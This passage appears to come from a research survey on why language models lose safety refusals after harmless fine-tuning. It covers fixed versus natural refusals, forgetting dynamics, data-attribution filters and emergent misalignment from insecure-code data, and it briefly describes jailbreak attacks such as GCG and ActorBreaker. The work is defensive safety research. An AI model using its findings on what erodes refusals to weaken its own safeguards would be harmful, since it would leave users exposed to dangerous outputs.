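$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The researchers measured the original model's perplexity on the safety-trained models' own answers. A perplexity of 3 means the original model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. On Llama, perplexity was 38.4 after training on fixed refusals and 3.6 after training on natural responses. On Qwen, the figures were closer (5.4 and 2.5), which may be why the two kinds of target differed least in retention on that model.

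Within each of the three settings, the correlation between perplexity and the later rise in the harmfulness score was between 0.49 and 0.67, so perplexity accounts for roughly a quarter to just under half of the variation. When the researchers pooled the settings, the correlation fell to 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Reducing perplexity below about 3 brought little further benefit. The measure might help a developer choose between several sets of refusals for one model, but it would be a poor way to compare different models.

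A smaller experiment is more convincing because it changed fewer things at once. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 50 answers from Alpaca-7B, kept the safe ones and used one as the preferred answer in DPO. They picked it by low perplexity, by high perplexity or at random.

| Preferred answer | Harmful before | Harmful after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% | 49% |
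| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% | 44% |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% | 39% |

Choosing answers at random gave the safest model at first, but choosing low-perplexity answers gave the safest model after the later training. Safety at release was therefore a poor guide to which model would be safest later. The differences are modest and come from one model, and low-perplexity answers may also differ in length or content.

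### How one training step changes another answer

A formula for a single training step helps explain why a model learns fixed refusals so quickly. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes joint work with Danica Sutherland, asks how training on one example $x_u$, with target $y_u$, changes the model's predictions for another example $x_o$. With learning rate $\eta$, the answer is

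$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's probabilities for $x_u$ and the target, written as a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. A large gap makes for a strong push.
- $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far the two examples depend on the same weights. It is the product of two tables of gradients, one showing how each weight affects the logits for $x_o$ and the other doing the same for $x_u$.
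- $\mathcal{A}$ turns the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities for $x_o$, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

A training step moves the weights by $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss on $x_u$. That gradient is the gap multiplied by the gradients of the example's logits. The step shifts the logits for $x_o$ by $-\eta\,\mathcal{K}\mathcal{G}$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts this shift into a change in log-probabilities. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it holds only for small steps.

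Suppose a model begins its answers to two different harmful prompts with "I", "Sure" or "The", with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for each prompt. Training on the first prompt with "I" as the target produces the gap $(-0.9, 0.6, 0.3)$. If $\eta\mathcal{K}$ multiplies by 0.1, the logits for the second prompt change by $(0.09, -0.06, -0.03)$. The weighted average of these changes is −0.036, and subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of $(0.126, -0.024, 0.006)$. The chance that the answer to the second prompt begins with "I" rises from 10% to about 11.3%, although the model did not train on that prompt.

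When a thousand training examples share a fixed refusal, they all raise the probability of the same tokens, and their effects on any similar prompt add together. With varied replies, one example may lower the probability of a token that the previous one raised. The formula therefore predicts that a model will quickly learn any fixed sentence, sensible or not, and will also give it in response to unseen harmful prompts, as Zhang and colleagues found.

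By the same reasoning, fast learning is usually a sign that an example agrees with similar examples. Ren trained a small network on artificial data and found that its predictions for easy examples moved directly to the correct label, because similar examples had the same label and all moved the prediction in the same direction. For a mislabeled example, the prediction first moved toward the label of the similar examples. Once the network had learned those examples, the gaps between its predictions and their labels were small, so they had less effect and the prediction zigzagged back toward the example's own label. Agreement between examples in a photograph collection reflects a real pattern, but fixed refusals agree because the developer wrote the same sentence many times.

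### The spread of refusal to similar prompts

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to safety training. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. To keep the calculation manageable, they considered only the first token of each answer and approximated $\mathcal{K}$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 25 ordinary ones.

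Harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones were highly similar, and their similarity stayed roughly constant during training. Refusals on the two kinds of prompt therefore rose together, and the trained models refused more than 20% of the alarming but harmless prompts. Training also had some effect on ordinary requests. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked to describe how a hurricane forms, the combined probability of a list of refusal openings reached about 10% early in training.

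Lu and colleagues then tested whether the similarity caused the spread. Before safety training, they trained the models to represent harmful prompts differently from alarming but harmless ones, which lowered $\mathcal{K}$ between the two groups. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the alarming but harmless prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark, compared with 34% without the extra training, while its safety on harmful prompts barely changed (94% compared with 95%). Similarity therefore probably causes the spread, although the extra training could have helped in other ways.

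The same mechanism could explain how harmless fine-tuning weakens a shared refusal template on many prompts at once. If fine-tuning changes how the model opens its answers to ordinary questions, part of that change should carry over to harmful ones. Lu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models further, so they did not test this. The formula may also predict poorly over a long training run, since Jin and Ren found almost no correlation between gradient similarity and forgetting.

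### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Safety training changes a model's predictions mostly over the first few tokens of its answer, and two recent papers try to explain why.

Lyu and colleagues start from the tendency of a language model to continue a text in the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its strict form, after some position $t_c$ the base model is nearly certain of every next token:

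$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{:t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The gap $\mathcal{G}$ at such a position is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$ long. If the model gives the next token of a refusal 99% probability, the gap is at most 0.014, and training on that token has almost no effect. If the model gives the first token 5% probability, the gap is at least 0.95. Nearly all of the learning then happens at the start of the refusal, and the rest of the refusal comes from what the model had already learned. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for DPO.

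Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. The researchers used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to measure the probability of each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first positions and then settled at a much higher level, but the researchers describe values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the gap still has a length of at least 0.5, and their formal bound no longer rules anything out. The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough that the weights change little in total. Autoregressive consistency therefore probably makes later tokens less informative, but not irrelevant.

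The other explanation is that safety training stops before the model has finished learning the later tokens. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal weakens with position because earlier tokens influence the prediction of more tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on.

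They look for the unfinished parts by finding base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. These tokens are a doubtful sign of incomplete training, because probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Most of the tokens they found were punctuation, formatting and common words, and there were fewer at later positions (35) than at the start (45).

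Their remedy has some bearing on retention. They gave four chat models extra training that penalized base-favored tokens in harmful contexts, then fine-tuned them on Dolly. After fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers was 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B with the extra training and 25.3% without it. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 4.4% and 21.4%. But on Llama-2, training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal worked equally well, so the gain may come from suitable extra safety training in general rather than from anything special about base-favored tokens.

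How much the effect of training concentrates on the first tokens also depends on what the model is learning to write. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the conversation before it decides how to respond. The effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. This fits the idea that training acts where the next token is still uncertain. The model may similarly have more to learn after the opening words of a natural response than after those of a fixed refusal, because the content of a natural response depends on the request.

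Greater depth did not make fixed refusals hold up better, however. Zhang and colleagues also trained their three models on fixed refusals that followed a harmful beginning. After the Alpaca training, the models gave harmful answers to 76%, 85% and 82% of the requests, compared with 75%, 87% and 80% with ordinary fixed refusals. Llama's rate rose by only 4.6 points during the Alpaca training, but it had already been 77% beforehand.

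### When early learning is not a sign of durability

If the refusals a model fits fastest are also the ones it loses most easily, a developer who trusted learning speed would mark the wrong behaviors as safe. This conflict is not yet firmly established, because Zhang and colleagues measured speed by matching words and retention by judging safety. Still, the results cast enough doubt on the rule that it probably needs a condition, and several are possible.

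The rule may hold only among examples with the same kind of target. All the evidence for it comes from ranking examples within one training run, whereas the comparison of fixed and natural refusals is between runs. Fixed refusals that a model learns early could outlast those it learns late, even if both fade sooner than natural ones. A developer with a mixed dataset would then have to rank the two kinds separately. No one has published such a ranking for refusals.

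The model's starting loss on an example may also matter. A model can get an example right early in training because it could nearly do the task beforehand, or because training changed it a lot in a short time. Natural responses fit the first explanation, with a starting loss of 1.23, and fixed refusals fit the second, with a starting loss of 6.74. The perplexity correlations and the experiment that selected answers by perplexity both support taking the starting loss into account. However, the weak pooled correlation and the mixed results on Qwen are evidence against perplexity being the whole explanation. Adding starting loss to the test would be easy, because it only requires recording the loss on every safety example before the first training step.

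A third possibility is that early learning is misleading when the model has found a shortcut. Kim and Kim have the best evidence that fixed wording encourages shortcuts. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on explanations of why requests were harmful, it answered 71% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation lowered this to 44%, nearly as low as the 39% with a stock refusal, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using fifteen different wordings of the refusal raised the 39% to 55%.

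They also added the refusal sentence only to responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. With "shoot", the rate at which the model answered harmless questions containing that word fell from 88% to 72%, while the rate for questions about drugs or killing hardly changed. The effect was less specific to the chosen word for "money". The answer rate for "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen.

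Zhang and colleagues did not find the same side effect. Their Llama model refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts in the same benchmark after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on natural responses. They used about nine times as many ordinary instructions, which may have taught the model to answer alarming but harmless questions regardless of how the refusals were worded. Fixed refusals were still more fragile in their experiments, with no visible increase in reliance on alarming words, so that shortcut is probably not the only cause of the fragility.

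The later data are a less likely explanation, because the fixed and natural versions of each model trained on the same later data. These data could still have affected the two versions differently. Image classifiers keep skills better when later training contains related examples, and Alpaca's answers, which are mostly fluent explanations, may reinforce natural refusals but not a stock sentence. Comparing the gradients of both kinds of refusal with those of the Alpaca examples would be a first check.

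Natural responses differ from fixed ones in length, variety, connection to the request and likelihood under the original model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these factors. Two more training runs would help separate variety from likelihood, one on a single refusal sentence that has high probability under the original model and the other on many different refusals that have low probability. If the single sentence lasted longer, the starting loss would be the better warning sign. If the varied refusals lasted longer, developers should worry more about repetition, which cannot be measured from one example at a time.

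## Which safety behaviors are lost first

Later fine-tuning may weaken some of a model's safety behaviors far more than others. Experiments so far suggest that which ones weaken most is partly consistent and partly dependent on the fine-tuning data. If the same behaviors weakened every time, a developer could find them once and reinforce them before release. But records from safety training alone could not reveal an order that depends on later data.

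### Safety and capability tasks in both orders

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on pairs of one safety task and one capability task, training each pair in both orders. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first task after training on the second.

There were three safety tasks:

- BBQ has multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype. One describes a neighborhood with a rich part and a poor part, then asks which group uses drugs. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. Other questions do contain the information needed.
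- ToxiGen asks the model to label statements about 13 demographic groups as toxic or not toxic.
- SaFeRDialogues asks for a graceful reply after someone objects to an unsafe remark. A classifier judges whether the reply is safe.

In each cell below, the first number is the loss on the safety task when the model learned that task first. The second is the loss on the capability task when the model learned that one first. Both are in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

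| Safety task | School science (ARC Easy) | Common sense, lettered options | Common sense, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 43.5 / 1.0 | 46.9 / 16.9 | 13.5 / 7.4 |
| ToxiGen | 6.9 / 0.1 | 4.0 / −0.1 | 38.1 / 9.3 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 4.4 / −1.0 |

The safety task lost more percentage points in all nine pairs, which the researchers link to the sharper curvature of the loss after training on BBQ and ToxiGen. But percentage points exaggerate the difference, because the capability tasks started with a smaller advantage over guessing. On the yes-or-no questions, the model started at 61.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on ToxiGen afterward removed 84% of that advantage, and training on the yes-or-no questions after ToxiGen removed 92% of the model's advantage on ToxiGen. When the yes-or-no task was paired with BBQ, it lost 67% of its advantage and BBQ lost 21%.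 So safety training isn't always more fragile than capability training.

The model still did well on BBQ questions that contained the answer but much worse on those that didn't. School science questions always have an answer among their options, so training on them may have taught the model to stop saying that it can't tell. If half the test questions lack the answer, a model that always picks a person or group can score at most 50%. The model scored 54.6% after training on science questions and 51.2% after training on lettered common-sense questions.

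The answer format also seems to matter, though there are too few tasks to be sure. Losses on BBQ, which uses lettered options, were largest after training on the two capability tasks that also use letters. Losses on ToxiGen, which has two fixed answers, were largest after the yes-or-no task. Ung and colleagues suggest that a shared format helps a model retain capability tasks, but losses on these two safety tasks were larger when the formats matched.

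The score on SaFeRDialogues hardly fell, but it may be a poor measure of retention. A model trained on the dataset with a learning rate ten times smaller already scored 95.4%, so the model may have learned little from it that could later be lost.

### Groups, harm categories and single examples

Within a single safety task, accuracy fell more for some groups than for others. Ung and colleagues call the difference between a group's drop and the overall drop "biased forgetting". After the science questions, accuracy on ToxiGen fell by 6.9 points overall but by about 14 points for statements about Muslims. After the yes-or-no questions, it fell by 38 points overall and 48 points for statements about Muslims. Accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims after each of the three capability tasks.

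The researchers used Kendall's tau to test whether the whole order of groups was stable. Tau is the share of group pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For ToxiGen, the ranking after the science questions had a tau of 0.69 with the ranking after the lettered common-sense questions, and 0.46 with the ranking after the yes-or-no questions. A tau of 0.46 means that the two rankings agree on 73% of pairs. For BBQ, the rankings after the science and yes-or-no questions had a tau of 0.72.

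Those are three of six comparisons. The other three, calculated from the group orders in the paper's charts, are 0.41 for ToxiGen and 0.11 and 0.06 for BBQ. Both near-zero values involve BBQ after the lettered common-sense questions, where no group's loss exceeded the average by more than 2.1 points. With differences that small, the ranking may be mostly noise. Also, each second round of training started from the best model of the first round, so some of the agreement could come from quirks of that model.

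Safety losses also vary by harm category. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless data consistently hurt safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. They suspect that the original safety data covered some categories better than others. If so, counting the safety examples in each category would be a simple way to predict which ones lose the most. But these counts could not explain all of the variation, because Ung and colleagues gave every demographic group the same number of training examples and still found uneven losses.

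The most direct evidence on single safety examples comes from Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*. They trained a model on safety examples, fine-tuned it on other data and tested it on the original examples at $T$ points along the way. Their score for example $i$ is

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{HS}_i^t > \text{HS}_i^0\big]$$

where $\text{HS}_i^t$ is 1 if the answer at point $t$ is harmful and 0 if it is not, and $\text{HS}_i^0$ is the value before fine-tuning. Unlike Toneva and colleagues' count of forgetting events, this adds up all the tests with a harmful answer, so one lasting loss can produce a high score.

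An example counts as forgotten if its score is above zero. The researchers compared three later tasks (film-review sentiment, school arithmetic and news classification), each mixed with 10% harmful examples, and found substantial overlap in which examples the model forgot. For the film reviews, raising the harmful share from zero to 10% or 20% roughly doubled the forgetting, but the model forgot many of the same examples.

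Two features of the design could inflate this overlap. A single harmful answer at any test is enough to count, so borderline prompts could appear in every list by chance. All three later tasks also contained harmful examples. Still, the result agrees with Jin and Ren's finding that language models forget some examples easily whatever they learn next. Chen and colleagues applied the result by finding vulnerable examples in a trial run on Alpaca with 10% harmful data, then emphasizing those examples in a new round of safety training. The new models gave fewer harmful answers after four later tasks, although the method also trains them to withstand small weight changes, which may account for some of the improvement.

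### Forgetting unsafe examples

The same process can run in the opposite direction, when safety training overwrites unsafe behavior. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, took models that had already had some safety training and fine-tuned them on 5,000 mixed examples, half of them unsafe. The rest were safe examples and ordinary tasks. They then trained the models on safe examples only and tracked how much of each earlier example survived. The forgetting rate for a prompt $x$ with learned text $y$ is

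$$r(t, x, y) = s\big(f(x, \theta^{t_0}), y\big) - s\big(f(x, \theta^{t}), y\big)$$

Here $f(x, \theta)$ is the model's output with weights $\theta$, $t_0$ is the start of the safety training, and $s$ is ROUGE-1, a score for how many words two texts share. If the score between the output and the learned text is 0.95 at the start and 0.35 later, the forgetting rate is 0.60.

LLaMA-7B forgot biased, toxic and harmful examples faster and more completely than safe examples or ordinary tasks. For biased examples, the gap was smaller in smaller models, and the smallest, a GPT-2 model with 334 million parameters, showed none. Models of every size forgot similar amounts of the other examples, so the gap came from larger models forgetting more of the unsafe ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models better detect that the unsafe examples contradict the new data, while the ordinary tasks are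 only unrelated to it.

The effect disappeared when the safe data concerned a different kind of safety. The forgetting rate for toxic examples was about 60% after 1,000 steps on non-toxic text, but about 19% after the same number of steps on unbiased answers to BBQ questions. The second rate is close to the 20.6% for ordinary tasks, so toxicity alone did not make an example easy to forget.

This explanation fits less well with the result that the model still forgot earlier toxic examples more than non-toxic ones when the researchers trained it on toxic text instead. But the forgetting rate measures word overlap, so the model could replace old toxic sentences with new ones and stay just as toxic. Judging content is usually a better way to measure safety behaviors than comparing wording, as it was for natural refusals.

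Zhao and colleagues also used the forgetting rate as a filter, deleting every example whose rate exceeded 0.1. This resembles second-split forgetting, which finds wrong labels by how soon a network forgets them. When a quarter of the data was unsafe, the filter's F1 score was 82.3 for biased examples, 81.2 for toxic ones and 68.7 for harmful ones. Flagging every example would score 40. When three-quarters of the data was unsafe, the scores rose to 91.1, 86.3 and 73.4, but flagging every example would score 85.7. The filter is therefore most informative when unsafe examples are a minority.

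### The return of forgotten behavior

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues switched between the mixed data and the safety data every 2,000 training steps. Each round of safety training removed the biased answers, but they came back immediately when training returned to the mixed data, so the safety training had suppressed them without erasing what the model had learned. Over several rounds, the model became more biased than it had been at first.

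Lost safety behaviors are also easy to restore. Ung and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy on their safety tasks by retraining on 5% of the original safety data, and in a separate test five optimization steps were enough for a similar recovery. *DataShield* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that a model's internal activations clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts both before and after harmless fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model was more likely to comply.

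Every forgetting score, including forgetting events and second-split forgetting time, records when an answer changed, which can happen while most of the learning behind it is intact. Suppose two refusals both fall from 95% to 20% of samples. Their retention is the same, but one might recover after five training steps and the other only after a full repeat of safety training. A researcher could tell them apart by retraining the model and comparing how quickly each refusal returns with how quickly a model that never had the behavior learns it. Even if a refusal would be easy to restore, the fine-tuned model can still give users dangerous instructions until it is retrained.

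It also suggests which records are likely to be useful. If a model still knows what is harmful and loses only its inclination to refuse, a score for how well it recognizes harm will predict little. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that a model that has "forgotten" unsafe examples may need very little to produce them again.

### Similarity between the safety data and the later data

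Zhao and colleagues' results depended on how the new data related to the old. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how this relation affects refusals in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with safe responses. For each later dataset, they ranked the safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the later examples. They trained some models on the 5,000 most similar safety examples and others on the 5,000 least similar.

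The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries. The "before" figures are averages over the subsets chosen for four later datasets.

| Model | Before, most similar | Before, least similar | After, most similar | After, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 39.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 16.7 | 10.3 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
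| Gemma-2-2B | 32.3 | 23.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.7 | 10.3 | 64.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 11.5 | 12.3 | 53.7 | 49.3 |

The models with the least similar safety data ended up safer in every row. Across all four later datasets, and with subsets of both 1,000 and 5,000 examples, they were safer in 35 of 36 comparisons, by about 6 points on average. With about 300 test prompts, most of the individual differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, so the consistency is better evidence than any one difference.

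However, the gap already averaged 3.9 points before fine-tuning, so only around 2 points of the final difference appeared during it. Similarity probably does make refusals less durable, but the effect is smaller than the final difference in scores. The amount of safety data mattered more. All five models gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning on SAMSum when they had been trained on all 7,774 safety examples rather than only the 5,000 least similar.

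Hsiung and colleagues propose that similar data activate the same internal pathways, so later training changes the weights that produce refusals. This seems to conflict with the image experiments, in which related later data helped a network remember. The results probably differ because the related photographs had matching labels, whereas a later instruction that resembles a harmful request comes with a helpful answer, which pushes the model toward compliance.

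Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless examples chosen by how strongly their gradients conflicted with the gradient for safety. For the version of a model with 256 extra safety examples, avoiding the strongly conflicting examples lowered the rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%. But even with the 100 least conflicting examples, every version gave unsafe answers more than 52% of the time. The choice of fine-tuning data affected how much safety was lost, but ordinary drift in the weights was enough to cause a large loss of safety.

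### Which added examples preserve refusal

A developer who controls the later fine-tuning can mix in some safety examples. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which types help most. They sorted a safety dataset into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 safety examples of a single type, repeating this for each type. Adding refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most.

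The next experiment tested whether the safety examples should cover many kinds of harm. Without any safety examples, about 58% of answers to adversarially reworded prompts from the SALAD-Bench benchmark were unsafe.

| Examples added | Chosen at random | Balanced across harm categories | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

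With 150 examples, using only refusals and balancing them across categories left about a quarter fewer unsafe answers than using random examples. With 1,000 examples, the selection method hardly mattered, probably because a large random sample covers most categories anyway. The larger sets also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The main experiment doesn't strictly measure retention, since its starting model seems to have had no safety training. But the balanced refusals also worked better than random examples in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 chat models, which did have refusals to preserve.

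How much a safety example helps also depends on whether the model already refuses the prompt. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split harmful prompts into those that a chat model already refused and those that it answered. They paired all the prompts with the same stock refusal and mixed one group or the other into later fine-tuning. In all three models tested, the prompts that the model had answered protected it better. A high difficulty score may therefore be a reason to train on a safety example again, provided that the example is not mislabeled.

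The same team retested Pham and colleagues' balanced refusals on seven later tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. Balanced refusals from the Aegis dataset lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of unsafe answers from 20.2% to 6.0%. Those from BeaverTails raised it to 27.9%, although random examples from that dataset raised it to 59.2%. Examples selected by how much refusal they added to the model's own response lowered it to 13.7%. Category and response type are evidently not enough to identify a useful safety example, and adding examples from a poor collection can be worse than adding none.

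### How much depends on the later data

The nine safety losses that Ung and colleagues measured allow a rough division between the behavior and the data that follow it. Write the loss on safety task $i$ after later task $j$ as

$$\text{loss}_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much more or less than average the safety task loses, $b_j$ does the same for the later task, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever is particular to that combination. Differences between safety tasks account for 52% of the variation, differences between later tasks for less than 1%, and the particular combinations for 48%. Nine numbers from one model cannot settle the shares, and the last one includes noise. But a perfect ranking of these safety tasks by average fragility would still have missed almost half of what happened.

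The overlap in Chen and colleagues' lists and the fairly stable order of groups in ToxiGen probably depend on the safety behavior itself, at least within one model, so scores from safety training might predict them. The effects of a shared answer format, a matching kind of safety and similar internal representations depend on how the behavior relates to the later data, so predicting them requires that data.

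The effect of a dataset also depends on the model. In the *DataRx* experiments without added safety data, school arithmetic was the most damaging of the seven tasks for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave 31.0% unsafe answers after training, and the least damaging for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave 15.6%. A developer who doesn't know what customers will train on can reasonably use per-example scores to decide which behaviors need reinforcement on average. To forecast the effect of one customer's dataset, the developer would do better to run a trial on the same model, using that dataset or one with a similar topic and answer format.

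## What data attribution has found about the loss of safety

Testing a model after fine-tuning it on a customer's dataset shows how much the dataset weakened the model's safety, but not which examples are responsible. Several teams have used data attribution to find those examples. They score every example in the dataset by how closely its effect on the model resembles the effect of harmful answers, then remove the top-scoring examples and retrain. Most of this research looks for the data that damages safety, and much less of it looks for the examples that teach a model to refuse.

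### Filtering a large instruction dataset

Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning collection that covers mathematics, code and conversation and includes some safety data. The scores measured how similar each example's gradient was to those of 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They computed compressed gradients with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and used only its last four blocks of layers to save time. Scoring the whole collection took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples, about 188,000, and named the remainder SafeTulu.

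To check the ranking, they fine-tuned four larger models on SafeTulu and on several comparison datasets, with three random seeds each. They then attacked the models with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which appends a computer-optimized string to a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
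|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by a judge model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by an earlier gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative, and equals 10.7 percentage points on Qwen. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SafeTulu lowered the rate by 4.7 points, while removing random examples lowered it by 2.0. A second attack, ActorBreaker, approaches the harmful request gradually over a conversation, and SafeTulu lowered its success rate by 3.0 to 6.7 points. The models kept roughly the same abilities and refused about as many harmless requests, so they did not become more robust by refusing everything.

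These results measure resistance to attack rather than retention. Tulu 3 contains examples that teach refusal, and Reddy and colleagues do not report how the models did before fine-tuning. SafeTulu may have preserved refusals the models already had or helped them learn better ones.

### Comparison with a content filter

The judge model in the table, Qwen3-8B, rated each prompt and response from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Using its ratings to filter out 20% of the data hardly helped the three smaller models. But Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so a content filter that has to remove a fifth of the data soon runs out of harmful examples.

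Reddy and colleagues also varied how much data each filter removed for Llama-3.2-1B. The judge's filter worked best when it removed 10% of the data, which lowered the attack success rate to 35.0%. Removing 10% with the gradient filter lowered the rate to 33.7%, a difference within the variation between seeds. The gradient filter was clearly better at 20%, where it lowered the rate to 30.3%. At 40%, the gradient filter no longer helped, and the judge's filter made the model easier to attack than training on all the data did.

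The judge may also have removed useful safety data. It rated the prompt together with the response, so a refusal could get a bad rating because of the request it answered. The judge removed 44.3% of WildGuardMix and 32.8% of WildJailbreak, two parts of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests.

### The harmless-looking examples

The gradient filter distinguished between examples that the judge treated much the same. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics subsets, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath and 17.2% and 19.4% of the other two. In NuminaMath, it removed solutions containing a Python error message 1.7 times as often as the average example. Elsewhere it favored simple requests to write a Python function over calculus problems, and word problems solved by a series of sums over those solved with explicit algebra. In two multilingual subsets,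 it removed English examples more often than examples in other languages.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. One subset of coding instructions fits this idea poorly, because the filter tended to remove general discussions of software architecture from it and keep answers with runnable code. Reddy and colleagues describe the patterns as suggestive, and they have not run the test they propose, which is to remove only the examples with error messages and retrain. In 2025, other researchers linked high self-influence in harmless fine-tuning data to a greater loss of safety.

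The gradient filter also removed 41.0% of WildGuardMix and 39.4% of WildJailbreak, yet the models trained on what remained were harder to attack. In the one pair of WildJailbreak examples the paper prints, the removed response is a stock apology, while the kept one declines and offers to discuss a legal alternative. Removed examples in this subset were also 21% shorter. This agrees with the evidence that fixed refusals are fragile, but one pair is weak evidence, and the filter may have selected examples more by the topic of the request than by the refusal. Removing only the stock refusals and retraining would show whether they were making the models easier to attack.

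### Narrow bad data and broad misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model is fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow domain and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the connection is visible in the gradients, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code. They took two models that others had fine-tuned on the insecure code, collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of the code.

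The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. Before the insecure-code training, the values were 0.431 and 0.552, close to or below chance. The connection therefore appeared mainly after the training had damaged the models, which limits its use for predicting that damage. Some of the connection may also come from familiarity, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones.

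The connection differed between models. Mistral's gradients still separated the two kinds of code when the harmful answers came from Qwen (0.832), but Qwen's gradients mostly ranked the two kinds in the wrong order when the harmful answers came from Mistral (0.247).

This experiment did not include retraining as a check, but Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 7B on another kind of data, 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the model's rate of misaligned answers only from about 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The least influential examples had therefore been diluting the effect of the others, though a model trained on them alone still became misaligned.

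The scores were informative across the whole ranking. The researchers trained a separate model on each tenth of the data. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and the least influential tenth a rate about 20 points lower. Part of this difference reflects how well the model learned the narrow task, since training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

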